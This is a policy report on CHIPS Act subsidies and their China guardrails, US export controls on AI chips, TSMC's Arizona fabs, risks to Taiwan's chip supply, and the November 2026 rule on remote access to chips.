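# CHIPS for America, Export Controls on China and the Governance of AI Computing Power

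## Chip subsidies, export controls and the conditions that join them

Through CHIPS for America, the US Department of Commerce distributes the chip manufacturing and research money in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The programme pays companies to build and expand chip factories in the United States (onshoring). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also part of the department, writes and enforces US export controls, and since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Conditions that officials call the guardrails link the subsidies to the export controls. A company that accepts CHIPS money also accepts limits on what it may build, research and license in China.

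### From design to data centre

*Semiconductors* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal spending for Congress, divides chip production into three stages: design, manufacturing on silicon wafers, and assembly, testing and packaging. American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design most of the world's AI chips, mostly with American software. They generally own no fabs (chip factories), so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For leading-edge chips, those made with 4, 3 and 2 nanometre processes, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan.

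A fab prints the design onto the wafer layer by layer over several months. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. American and Japanese companies supply most of the other tools. Separately, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit, and most packaging capacity of this kind is also in Taiwan. Manufacturers build the packaged chips into servers, which cloud companies install in data centres. The United States has more of these data centres than any other country.

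Compute governance means steering who can develop and use AI, and how, through the chips and data centres it needs. Governments can control chips more easily than algorithms, which anyone can copy, because a chip is an object that inspectors can count and that only one buyer can have at a time. The supply chain is also narrow enough that a government with legal power over ASML, TSMC or Nvidia has some power over everyone who buys from them. It could use that power to keep chips from a rival, or to make the owners of large data centres report what they run. So far the United States has mostly done the first, through export controls.

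### The money and the controls

Congress put $52.7 billion into the CHIPS Act. The Commerce Department oversees $50 billion of it: $39 billion in incentives for factories and equipment, and $11 billion for research. The rest went to defence, international and workforce programmes. The Act also created a tax credit for investment in chip factories, at first 25% of the qualifying cost. In July 2025 Congress raised the rate to 35% for property that enters service after the end of that year. Companies must begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify. The credit has no overall cap, so for a very large fab it can be worth more than the grant.

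By July 2026 Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects, including TSMC's fabs in Arizona, by GAO's count. Commerce normally pays when a company reaches a milestone, such as finishing a building or installing equipment, and by April 2026 it had paid out only $13.1 billion. Nearly 40% of the 40 projects with awards in July 2025 were meant to produce leading-edge logic chips, the category that includes AI processors, according to GAO's *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025).

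The research money has fared worse. Commerce cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion, mostly the $7.4 billion for Natcast, the nonprofit chosen to run a national semiconductor centre. It also terminated one of three $100 million awards for advanced packaging research and left the other two unresolved. GAO found no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements in either area. The packaging gap matters for AI chips because a processor made in an American fab cannot be used in a data centre until it is joined to its memory.

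The export controls began in October 2022, when BIS started requiring licences to sell China AI chips above a set performance level, or US tools for fabs that make advanced logic or memory chips. Its foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods that companies make abroad with US technology or tools. Nvidia responded with chips whose slower connections kept them just inside the limits, so in October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test and relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the main threshold of 4,800. In December 2024 BIS added HBM and more kinds of chipmaking tools to the controls. It changed the chip rules again in January and November 2026.

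### The guardrails rule

Congress wrote the guardrails into the CHIPS Act in general terms. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the CHIPS offices, set out the details in a September 2023 rule, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding*. The rule covers four "countries of concern" (China, Iran, North Korea and Russia), though in practice the argument is about China. Its two main conditions are both named for the government's right to claw back the money.

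The expansion clawback limits new chipmaking capacity in those countries for ten years from the date of the award. An existing fab may grow by no more than 5% over that period, or 10% if it makes legacy chips. Legacy means 28 nanometres or older for logic chips and fewer than 128 layers for flash memory. The September text referred only to expanding an "existing" facility, so a company could have read it as permission to build a new one. That December an amendment, NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), ruled out that reading by counting the construction of any new fab as an expansion. An exception remains for legacy fabs that mainly serve the local market.

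Take a fab in China that starts 1.2 million wafers a year when its owner signs the award agreement.

| Type of fab | What the owner may do over ten years |
|---|---|
| Existing fab, chips newer than legacy | Add 60,000 wafer starts a year (5%) |
| Existing fab, legacy chips | Add 120,000 wafer starts a year (10%) |
| New legacy fab, or legacy growth beyond 10% | Build, if at least 85% of output by value serves the local market |
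| New fab, chips newer than legacy | Nothing |

These are totals for the whole decade. (The September rule withdraws the legacy fab's exemption at growth of "10 percent or more", so the fab would need to stay slightly below 120,000 to be safe.) The 85% test depends on where each chip's final user is. If the fab sells a chip to a phone assembler in Shenzhen and the phone goes to Germany, that chip counts against the owner. Companies complained that they often cannot trace their products that far, and NIST replied that they could learn to do so.

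NIST deliberately left a large gap in the 5% limit, which counts growth only if it comes from an added cleanroom, production line or other physical space. If the owner installs faster machines on its existing lines and gets 1.4 million wafer starts from the same building, it has not expanded under the rule. Chipmakers had argued that they must constantly replace equipment to stay competitive, and NIST agreed, adding that floor space is easier to monitor than output. The rule therefore leaves any limits on better machines to BIS.

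Under the technology clawback, an award holder may not knowingly do joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or license technology to one, if the technology is on Commerce's list of national security concerns. Nearly any company organised under Chinese law counts as such an entity. So does a Chinese citizen in China, but not one working lawfully in a country such as South Korea. The rule exempts patents, work on technical standards, the use of outside packaging services, and research among companies under common control. It also exempts projects that were already under way if the award agreement lists them.

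The two restrictions carry different penalties. After a forbidden expansion, Commerce may take back the whole award or accept an agreement that reduces the security risk. If the award holder itself carries out forbidden research or licensing, the Act requires Commerce to recover the full amount. If a parent or sister company is at fault instead, Commerce again has discretion.

### Where the guardrails and export controls overlap

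NIST took several of its definitions from BIS. Every organisation on the Entity List, the BIS register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods, is a foreign entity of concern. The memory thresholds for legacy chips match those in the export controls of the time. When companies asked what research "relates to" a sensitive technology, NIST answered that any project needing an export licence would reasonably qualify.

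The guardrails reach further than the export rules in other respects. One commenter wanted NIST to limit the technology clawback to technology already under the export rules. NIST refused, partly because award holders have operations abroad that those rules do not necessarily cover. The clawback therefore covers some silicon carbide and other compound chips that BIS does not control on national security grounds, as well as joint research that starts from published findings. Award holders cannot use an export licence as a defence. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the rule describes the research and licensing restrictions as "potentially more restrictive" than a BIS licence and rules out exemptions.

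The limits on the rule's coverage are just as important for governing AI through chips. The rule binds only companies that hold a CHIPS agreement. Companies that claim only the tax credit face a similar Treasury ban on expansion in China for ten years after the subsidised property enters service. The expansion limit does not cover factories that make chipmaking tools or materials, but it does cover the slicing and polishing of wafers. None of these provisions restricts the sale of finished chips, and NIST added an exception to make clear that selling a product is not "technology licensing". A company could therefore comply with every guardrail and still ship AI processors to Chinese customers, if BIS allowed it.

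### Samsung and SK Hynix

Samsung and SK Hynix are the hardest cases, because each has a CHIPS award and large fabs in China. In December 2024 Commerce awarded Samsung up to $4.745 billion for its site in Texas, and SK Hynix up to $458 million for a plant in Indiana to package HBM. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash in Dalian, in a fab it agreed to buy from Intel in 2020. Competitive flash now has far more than 128 layers, so the 5% limit applies to a modern flash plant. Without the exemption for research among related companies, either company might have lost its award for sharing a process with its own Chinese subsidiary.

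For daily operations, though, the licences for tools matter more than the guardrails. BIS at first waived its controls for foreign-owned fabs in China. In August 2025 Commerce announced that it would revoke those waivers, which it called a "Biden-era loophole", and said it did not intend to license upgrades. It replaced the waivers with annual licences that limit the quantity of equipment. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports that by November 2026 SK Hynix was negotiating a 2027 licence just to keep its existing Dalian plant supplied, and separately asking for tools to fill empty cleanroom space there. Commerce had neither granted nor formally refused the second request. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told the company that the US did not want more American tools used to upgrade or expand Chinese capacity.

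The guardrails alone might not have stopped that expansion. The cleanroom already exists, and Commerce may record an unfinished fab in the award agreement at its designed capacity. Any growth from a new production line would be measured against that figure. The binding restriction on Dalian is therefore probably the export licence, which Commerce can tighten every year, rather than the ten-year promise. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reported that both companies were raising equipment spending on existing lines at their Chinese flash plants through 2027, while access to Western tools grew less predictable. The expansion clawback does not apply to such spending.

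### From grants to share stakes

In August 2025 the government changed what it asks in return for CHIPS money. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 22 describes an agreement under which Commerce would pay Intel $8.87 billion, made up of $5.7 billion still due from its CHIPS award and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to supply chips for defence and intelligence. Intel had expected this money as grants, but now had to issue up to 433.3 million shares in return, about 9.9% of the company. Commerce must generally vote those shares as Intel's board recommends. It also received warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51% within five years. The investment has done very well so far, with GAO putting the stake at $44.6 billion in July 2026.

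In exchange, Commerce reduced Intel's obligations. The August 22 agreement treated them as discharged "to the maximum extent permissible under applicable law", but left unclear whether that included the China guardrails. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27, which describes the amended award, shows that the guardrails remain. Commerce removed the project milestones, the profit-sharing terms and the workforce requirements that went beyond existing law. The limits on expanding capacity in certain foreign countries still apply, as do those on joint research and licensing, and Intel may still have to repay some or all of the money if it breaches them. These conditions come from the statute, which probably explains why they outlasted the ones Commerce negotiated itself.

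It is unclear how readily Commerce would enforce the China-related conditions on Intel's CHIPS award. Commerce has already paid out the full $7.865 billion, so it can no longer withhold a payment and can only demand money back. Because the government owns roughly a tenth of Intel, it would bear roughly a tenth of any repayment, along with its share of any fall in the stock price. Commerce has given up more on the domestic conditions. It counts all six of Intel's projects as complete because Intel has spent the required sum, and it no longer asks for progress reports on the old milestones. Taxpayers have therefore lost the contractual assurance that a particular fab will open.

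Equity stakes have since become normal. GAO lists $500 million for SandboxAQ, $250 million for I-Pulse and $150 million for xLight, which is developing a new light source for extreme ultraviolet lithography, all in return for equity. In July 2026 Commerce signed letters of intent with seven more companies for a total of $874 million. The largest amount, up to $300 million, would go to GlobalFoundries to place optical links beside AI processors. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* lists a minority, non-controlling stake as a condition of each, though Commerce still has to approve the final awards.

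It is less clear whether the guardrails apply to these newer deals, because both clawbacks are in the part of the law on manufacturing incentives and this money comes from the research part. GlobalFoundries is already bound by the guardrails through its manufacturing award. For a start-up with only a research award, limits on dealings with China may depend on what Commerce writes into the individual contract.

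### Do export controls undercut the subsidies?

Chip companies have long objected that export controls cost them the Chinese revenue that pays for research and new factories. If so, Commerce is weakening the firms it subsidises. The best recent evidence comes from Solidigm, SK Hynix's American flash-memory subsidiary, which planned to spend about $45 billion on two fabs in Marcy, New York, and perhaps $100 billion over time. Solidigm wanted to expand the Dalian plant in China first, arguing that it needed the income to build in America. It made the New York plan conditional on export licences for Dalian, and its executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August. Solidigm dropped the plan on December 4, 2026, with the licences still not granted, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). A spokesperson for New York's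 governor blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment.

This is a real loss, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the people who confirmed the decision also cited a slowdown in the flash market. Prices fell across all product lines in November, and the research firm TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027. SK Hynix had already shelved a US share listing for Solidigm in October. A company in that position might have postponed a $45 billion project with or without its licences, and it had reason during the negotiations to present the licences as decisive. The parent company, SK Hynix, also earned record profits in 2025, largely from HBM. The dispute was also over growth that SK Hynix hoped for in China, and its Dalian plant has not closed.

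Defenders of the controls can add that the subsidies exist to replace this kind of revenue. If all $45 billion had qualified for the 35% tax credit, Solidigm would have received nearly $16 billion, although it would have had to start building by the end of December. The alternative was to let the company earn the money by using American tools to make more flash, and more advanced flash, in China, which the controls are meant to prevent.

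That defence is strongest where no Chinese company can make a comparable product, but in flash memory Yangtze Memory Technologies can. The Korea Times names it as a growing competitor to both Korean firms. If it ends up supplying the customers that a larger Dalian plant would have served, New York will have lost a factory because of the refusal, and China will not be short of flash memory.

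## TSMC Arizona and planning for the loss of Taiwan's chips

Buyers of AI processors mostly depend on one company, TSMC in Taiwan, while buyers of flash memory can choose among several suppliers in several countries. Taiwan makes about 90% of the advanced logic chips that AI requires, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations article *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* (2023) also gave a figure of about 90%, but for TSMC's share of the world's leading-edge chips. The two measures were nearly the same then because TSMC made all of its leading-edge chips in Taiwan, but they have begun to diverge now that it also makes 4 nanometre chips in Arizona. The 2026 figure is probably a round estimate rather than a new count, since it matches the one from three years earlier.

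### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

In a quarantine, China's coast guard would inspect or turn back some ships bound for Taiwan and call it law enforcement. The fabs could keep running. Finished chips are small and valuable and mostly leave by air, so shipments might continue as long as China did not interfere with the airports. The damage would come from delays, insurance costs and the threat of escalation.

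In a blockade, China's navy and air force would close the sea and air routes to Taiwan. The fabs would be undamaged but would soon stop production. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores only a couple of weeks' worth of natural gas, and a power cut can ruin the wafers a fab is processing. Fabs also need constant deliveries of chemicals and spare parts. Any finished chips would be stuck on the island. If the blockade ended without fighting, production might recover within months.

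An invasion could destroy the fabs and scatter the people who run them, and replacing them would take years. Stratechery's January 2026 essay *TSMC Risk* points out that China could also destroy the fabs with missiles alone. Capturing them intact would probably not help China much. CFR argues that China could not operate them without continued access to American and allied equipment.

The best-known estimate of the economic damage comes from a confidential study commissioned in 2022 by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chip companies. It found that US output would fall by 11% if Taiwan's chips stopped arriving, TechSpot reports. The study put China's loss at 16%. Outsiders cannot check its assumptions about how long the stoppage would last or how quickly manufacturers would find substitutes. The association was also lobbying for chip subsidies that year,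 so a high estimate served its interests.

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would cut output in the first year by about 10% worldwide, 6.7% in the United States and 16.7% in China. A blockade would cut it by 5% worldwide, 3.3% in the United States and 8.9% in China. These estimates include sanctions and financial panic as well as missing chips, yet the American loss is well below 11%. The gap probably reflects different assumptions about how much other production stops without chips. Both studies also predate most of the current spending on AI data centres. By the second quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue.

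### What Arizona makes

TSMC's site in Phoenix is the main American insurance against these losses, and so far one of its fabs is producing chips.

| Facility | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Building complete; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and A16, a later process | Equipment due in September 2027; volume production by the end of the decade |
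| Fourth fab | No process given | At site preparation in July 2026 |
| Fifth fab | No process given | Construction began on December 4, 2026; no production date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction began in 2026; no opening date |

Most of these dates come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The equipment date for the third fab and the status of the fourth are from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and the third-quarter target is from EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026).

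Much of the current output goes into phones and computers. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, for products including the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch. AMD has shipped millions of processors from the site, according to *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026). Nvidia has received its first AI wafer from Phoenix, but had to send it to Taiwan for packaging.

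Arizona will stay behind Taiwan for some years. TSMC already sells 2 nanometre chips from Taiwan and plans volume production of the next process, A14, in 2028. It says A14 will come to Phoenix too, but has given no date. It is also still building faster at home, with 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs planned in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad, according to 张's account of the October 2026 earnings call, *台积电法说会*. The company has also begun to look at sites in Texas, Focus Taiwan reported in *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

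### Who is paying, and why TSMC is building

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona totals $265 billion, which is meant to pay for 12 fabs and packaging plants and a research centre. At the December 4 groundbreaking, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, spoke of an additional $100 billion, and President Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC later explained that Wei was referring to money he had already announced in July and that the total had not changed, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The White House nevertheless repeated the higher figure.

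TSMC's CHIPS award is $6.6 billion, according to Manufacturing Dive. That is about 10% of the $65 billion TSMC had committed by early 2025 and 2.5% of its current total commitment. TSMC's 2026 capital budget is $60 billion to $64 billion, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), so the whole grant would cover less than six weeks of that spending.

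The tax credit is worth much more. If TSMC spends $20 billion on qualifying property for one fab, it gets $7 billion back. Construction had to start by the end of the year to qualify for the credit, which may help explain why TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab in December.

The CHIPS Act grant probably mattered most at the start. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, two years before Congress passed the act, though it was already hoping for subsidies. Federal money then made it easier to expand from one fab to three. But TSMC added the next $200 billion in March 2025 and July 2026 without a larger grant, so something else must explain most of the investment.

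The Commerce Department credits the January 2026 trade deal between the United States and Taiwan with bringing in Taiwanese investment. Washington cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%. In return, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit guarantees. According to Tom's Hardware, the companies' $250 billion includes the $100 billion that TSMC had announced in March 2025, so the deal cannot have caused that part.

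The chip tariff that took effect the same month is too narrow to have moved much production by itself. It adds 25% to the price of imported processors in two performance bands, which include chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, a guide to the rules by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists exemptions for large US data centres, research, start-ups, consumer electronics, repairs and government use, among others. The tariff falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States for testing on their way to China.

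The threat of a broader tariff is a stronger incentive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has told chip executives to buy half their chips from US fabs or face tariffs of 100%. Under the trade deal, while TSMC builds a fab in the United States, it may import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of any such tariffs, and 1.5 times once the fab is finished. A plan for 100,000 wafers a year would exempt imports of 250,000 a year during construction. This gives TSMC a good reason to announce large plans early.

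Wei also cites demand from American customers, who supply about 77% of TSMC's revenue, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網's *台積電亞利桑那廠12/4辦擴建典禮 2奈米考慮落腳德州*. In January TSMC moved the second fab's opening from 2028 to the second half of 2027 at these customers' request, Focus Taiwan reported. Demand explains why TSMC is building so much, but not why it is building in Arizona. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to take 2 to 3 percentage points off its gross margin at first and 3 to 4 points later. With a gross margin of nearly 68%, it can afford the reduction, but it would be unlikely to accept it without some pressure from governments or customers.

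Most likely, AI demand set the scale of the investment, while tariffs and customers' worries about Taiwan pushed more of it to the United States. It is hard to be more precise because Wei has reason to flatter both the president and the customers. The $265 billion is not a fixed obligation. When an analyst asked for the timetable in July, Wei said it would depend on the market.

The administration's targets look out of reach. TechSpot describes Lutnick's goal as moving 40% of Taiwan's chip manufacturing to the United States, which Taiwan has called "impossible". The Stimson Center describes a more modest goal of meeting 40% of American demand for advanced chips from domestic fabs by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. Even that is doubtful, because TSMC will probably have only two Arizona fabs in volume production by then.

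### If Taiwan's output stopped

Multiplying two numbers gives a rough estimate of the share of the AI chip supply that would survive the loss of Taiwan's chips. The first is the share of advanced wafers made outside Taiwan, which the Stimson Center puts at about 10%. The second is the fraction of those wafers that packaging plants outside Taiwan could turn into finished processors. This has to be a guess, because TSMC does not publish output for each site.

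This scenario for 2028 assumes that output doubles at fabs outside Taiwan, as Arizona's second fab and others start up, and grows by 30% in Taiwan. The 30% figure is cautious, since TSMC expects its revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026 alone. If today's world output is 100 units, the result is as follows.

| | Now | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers from Taiwan | 90 | 117 |
| Wafers from elsewhere | 10 | 20 |
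| Share of wafers that survives | 10% | 15% |
| Finished supply if plants elsewhere can package a quarter of them | 2.5% | 4% |
| If they can package half | 5% | 7% |
| If they can package all | 10% | 15% |

Packaging is the tightest limit in both years. Doubling the wafers raises the surviving share by only about half, because Taiwan's production is growing too. Going from a quarter to full packaging quadruples the share. Samsung and Intel have some advanced packaging outside Taiwan, but customers would have to redesign or requalify their products to use it, which could take many months.

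The 2028 figures depend heavily on when new packaging plants open in Arizona. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground on one in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028. TSMC's own plant will probably come later, since Wei has said a new fab takes two to three years to build. If both plants are late, the United States could have a working 3 nanometre fab in 2028 and still be unable to package most of its AI chips.

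The wafer share could rise in an emergency, because the US government could push TSMC to make AI processors instead of phone chips in Arizona. That would worsen the packaging shortage. Existing inventory would not help for long. TSMC held 87 days of inventory in mid-2026, but much of it was presumably unfinished wafers in Taiwan.

HBM would be less of a constraint, at least at first, because South Korean output alone would far exceed what the few remaining processors could use. But TSMC makes the base die, the logic chip at the bottom of the stack, for some of the newest HBM on its 3 nanometre process, according to TrendForce (2026). Memory makers would need older designs or another foundry for those dies.

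Materials could become a problem for Arizona as well. Qatar normally produces 34% of the world's helium, which fabs need, and has halted production because of the war in Iran. Chinese companies supply nearly all the world's gallium and germanium. China has already restricted exports of both, and would have good reason to do so again during a crisis over Taiwan. Arizona's dependence on engineers in Taiwan is harder to measure. Arizona can run its existing processes with its current staff, but it probably relies on colleagues in Taiwan when something goes wrong, and certainly does for new processes.

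All these percentages refer to new chips. Existing data centres would keep running, so the United States would retain most of its current computing power for several years, but it would lose the ability to add more or to replace worn-out processors.

### The silicon shield

Many Taiwanese worry that each new fab in Arizona gives Americans less reason to defend them. Their worry draws on the idea of a silicon shield, which holds that the United States would come to Taiwan's aid because it needs the island's chips. The idea also holds that China's own need for those chips deters it from attacking.

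The Stimson Center concedes that Washington's forceful approach to onshoring has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States, but argues that Taiwan's silicon shield could still grow stronger because joint investment on this scale ties American interests more closely to Taiwan's. But a factory in Phoenix gives Americans a stake in TSMC, which is not quite the same as a stake in Taiwan. The two interests will remain closely linked as long as TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan and introduces them there first.

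The fear that the United States will abandon Taiwan also looks premature. If fabs outside Taiwan make 15% of advanced wafers in 2028, the United States will need the island nearly as much as it does now. CFR expects that reliance to last for decades. The fear makes more sense for the late 2030s, if TSMC completes all 12 facilities and moves new processes to Arizona more quickly.

CFR is more sceptical about deterring China. It argues that Beijing's claim to Taiwan is older than the chip industry, and that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic cost. This argument is persuasive for that case, but less useful for judging whether China would start a war without a declaration, when it could choose its moment or keep waiting. CFR also accepts that Taiwan's chips act as a "brake" by raising the cost of force. The shield might therefore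 delay a war, but would not prevent one that Beijing thought necessary.

Stratechery argues that American policy has weakened the part of the shield that rests on China's own need for TSMC's chips. If the United States had decisive military AI and China could not buy the chips to match it, China's best move might be to destroy TSMC. The essay therefore recommends letting Chinese companies buy from both Nvidia and TSMC, while denying China's own fabs the tools they need. On this view, export controls weaken deterrence more than TSMC's Arizona fabs do. But allowing these purchases would immediately give China more computing power, and nobody can measure how much they would deter an attack.

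### Disabling the fabs or evacuating the engineers

If deterrence failed, Taiwan or its allies might try to keep the fabs out of Chinese hands. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, examine four ways of doing so: destroying the fabs, quietly sabotaging key machines, evacuating essential staff, and relying on sanctions and international law.

They see little value in destroying Taiwan's chip fabs, either as a threat or as a plan. China cares more about Taiwan than about its chips, so the threat would probably not stop an invasion. Carrying it out would wreck the island's most important industry, and Taiwan's leaders might prefer to keep the fabs and see how the war went. American advice to blow them up could also lead Taiwan to think the United States did not intend to fight for it.

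Sabotage is more credible, although Yadav and Reason regard it as a last resort. Lithography machines need constant attention from skilled technicians and are easy to disable. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML had told Dutch officials it could disable its machines in Taiwan remotely. If CFR is right that China could not run the fabs without foreign support, sabotage would add less than it seems to. It would mainly stop China from running the machines for a few months on stored parts, or from studying them.

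None of this would save any chips for the United States. Only evacuating engineers might, because those who reached Arizona could help to expand production there, but Yadav and Reason think an evacuation unlikely. Someone would have to decide in advance which employees were irreplaceable, and then get them out while the ports and airports were under attack. Many might refuse to leave their families. Taiwan's government would also find it hard to prepare openly, since everyone else would take a published list of people to fly out first as a sign that it expected to lose.

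## The November 2026 export rules and whether domestic fabs make AI chips easier to govern

American fabs might also be useful in peacetime. The US government may find it easier to learn who holds AI chips, or to limit what some buyers do with them, if the chips are made in Phoenix rather than Taiwan. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is a good test of this idea because it greatly extends American control over AI chips and applies equally to chips from both places.

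### Renting chips abroad

Before November, a seller needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, including to a subsidiary in Malaysia. But the company could rent the same chips from a Malaysian data centre. According to the law firm Wiley's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes most of this gap.

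It does so by regulating the chips rather than the rental itself. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or moves them within or between foreign countries, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give certain companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. These are companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking how the chips will be used.

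A data centre operator may also need a licence after it has bought the chips. If an operator in Malaysia buys chips to serve a local bank and then rents them to a Chinese AI company, the change of use requires a licence, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS will decide applications case by case. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is probably the main pressure on them, since continuing an old contract does not involve moving any chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of past arrangements contestable.

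Nvidia rates the fastest version of its H100 chip at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. About 760 of these chips reach the threshold, enough to fill 95 of the usual eight-chip servers.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 (2024) | about 36,000 | about 334 |

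A cluster of this size can still train a capable model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed. That would take about five months on 760 chips. Newer models need much more computing power. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which is 13 to 130 times the threshold. A trained model can run on a few chips, so the rule restricts Chinese companies' training abroad much more than their use of finished models.

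A Chinese company might also split its work among several operators. The limit applies to one data centre, or to several that share work and data as a single system. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of four unconnected operators would have 2,800, with every operator below the limit. BIS might decide that the customer's own software had linked the data centres, but it would first have to discover the arrangement. Barnett considers distributed training one of the main ways someone could build a dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters.

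An exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick videos or products, raises a similar problem. These systems run on the same chips as chatbots, so an operator needs a way to tell which one its customer is running.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because Commerce sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt if the government receives monthly reports. Commerce says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. BIS will have to enforce the rule, although its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury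 Department and the National Security Council with writing it.

### How the rules reach a fab in Taiwan

These licences apply to Taiwanese chips because of the foreign direct product rule. An advanced chip from a foreign fab comes under US export law if the manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or if essential equipment in the fab is a product of such technology. TSMC's fabs all depend on American tools. If TSMC makes a processor in Taiwan, a second Taiwanese company packages it and a third builds it into a server, shipping the server to Malaysia may still require an American licence, even though it has never been in the United States.

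In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the foreign direct product rule worldwide. It would also have divided the world into tiers with different access to chips, and controlled exports of some AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and announced in May 2025 that it would drop it. The November rule formally repeals most of it, including the controls on weights, but keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, which Morrison Foerster regards as a major development.

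Foundries must also check whose chips they are making. A designer can order through another company, and a foundry cannot always tell from a design where the chip will end up. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC die inside a Huawei AI processor, four years after the United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC. The order had apparently come through Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer.

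In January 2025 BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) responded by requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. They could overcome the presumption if, for instance, BIS had approved the designer or a trusted packager confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The November rule removes some of these options for designers in countries where AI chips need a licence, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. Legitimate start-ups there may struggle to get even modest chips made, but the rule will also make it harder for front companies to place orders.

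### What American soil adds

US export law already covers chips from Taiwan, so a domestic fab helps only where the government needs more than legal coverage, most clearly in inspections. BIS can send officers to a company in Taiwan only with Taiwan's consent. At a fab in Phoenix, federal agents could get a search warrant, a judge could stop a shipment, and prosecutors could charge the managers. These powers would be most useful for the foundry checks, because much of the evidence is in the fab's order books.

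It is less clear that the government needs them to make TSMC cooperate. American customers supply most of TSMC's revenue and American companies supply many of its tools, so the company already has strong reasons to answer questions from Washington. Its investment in Arizona adds another, because US courts can now seize valuable property there if TSMC breaks the rules in Taiwan.

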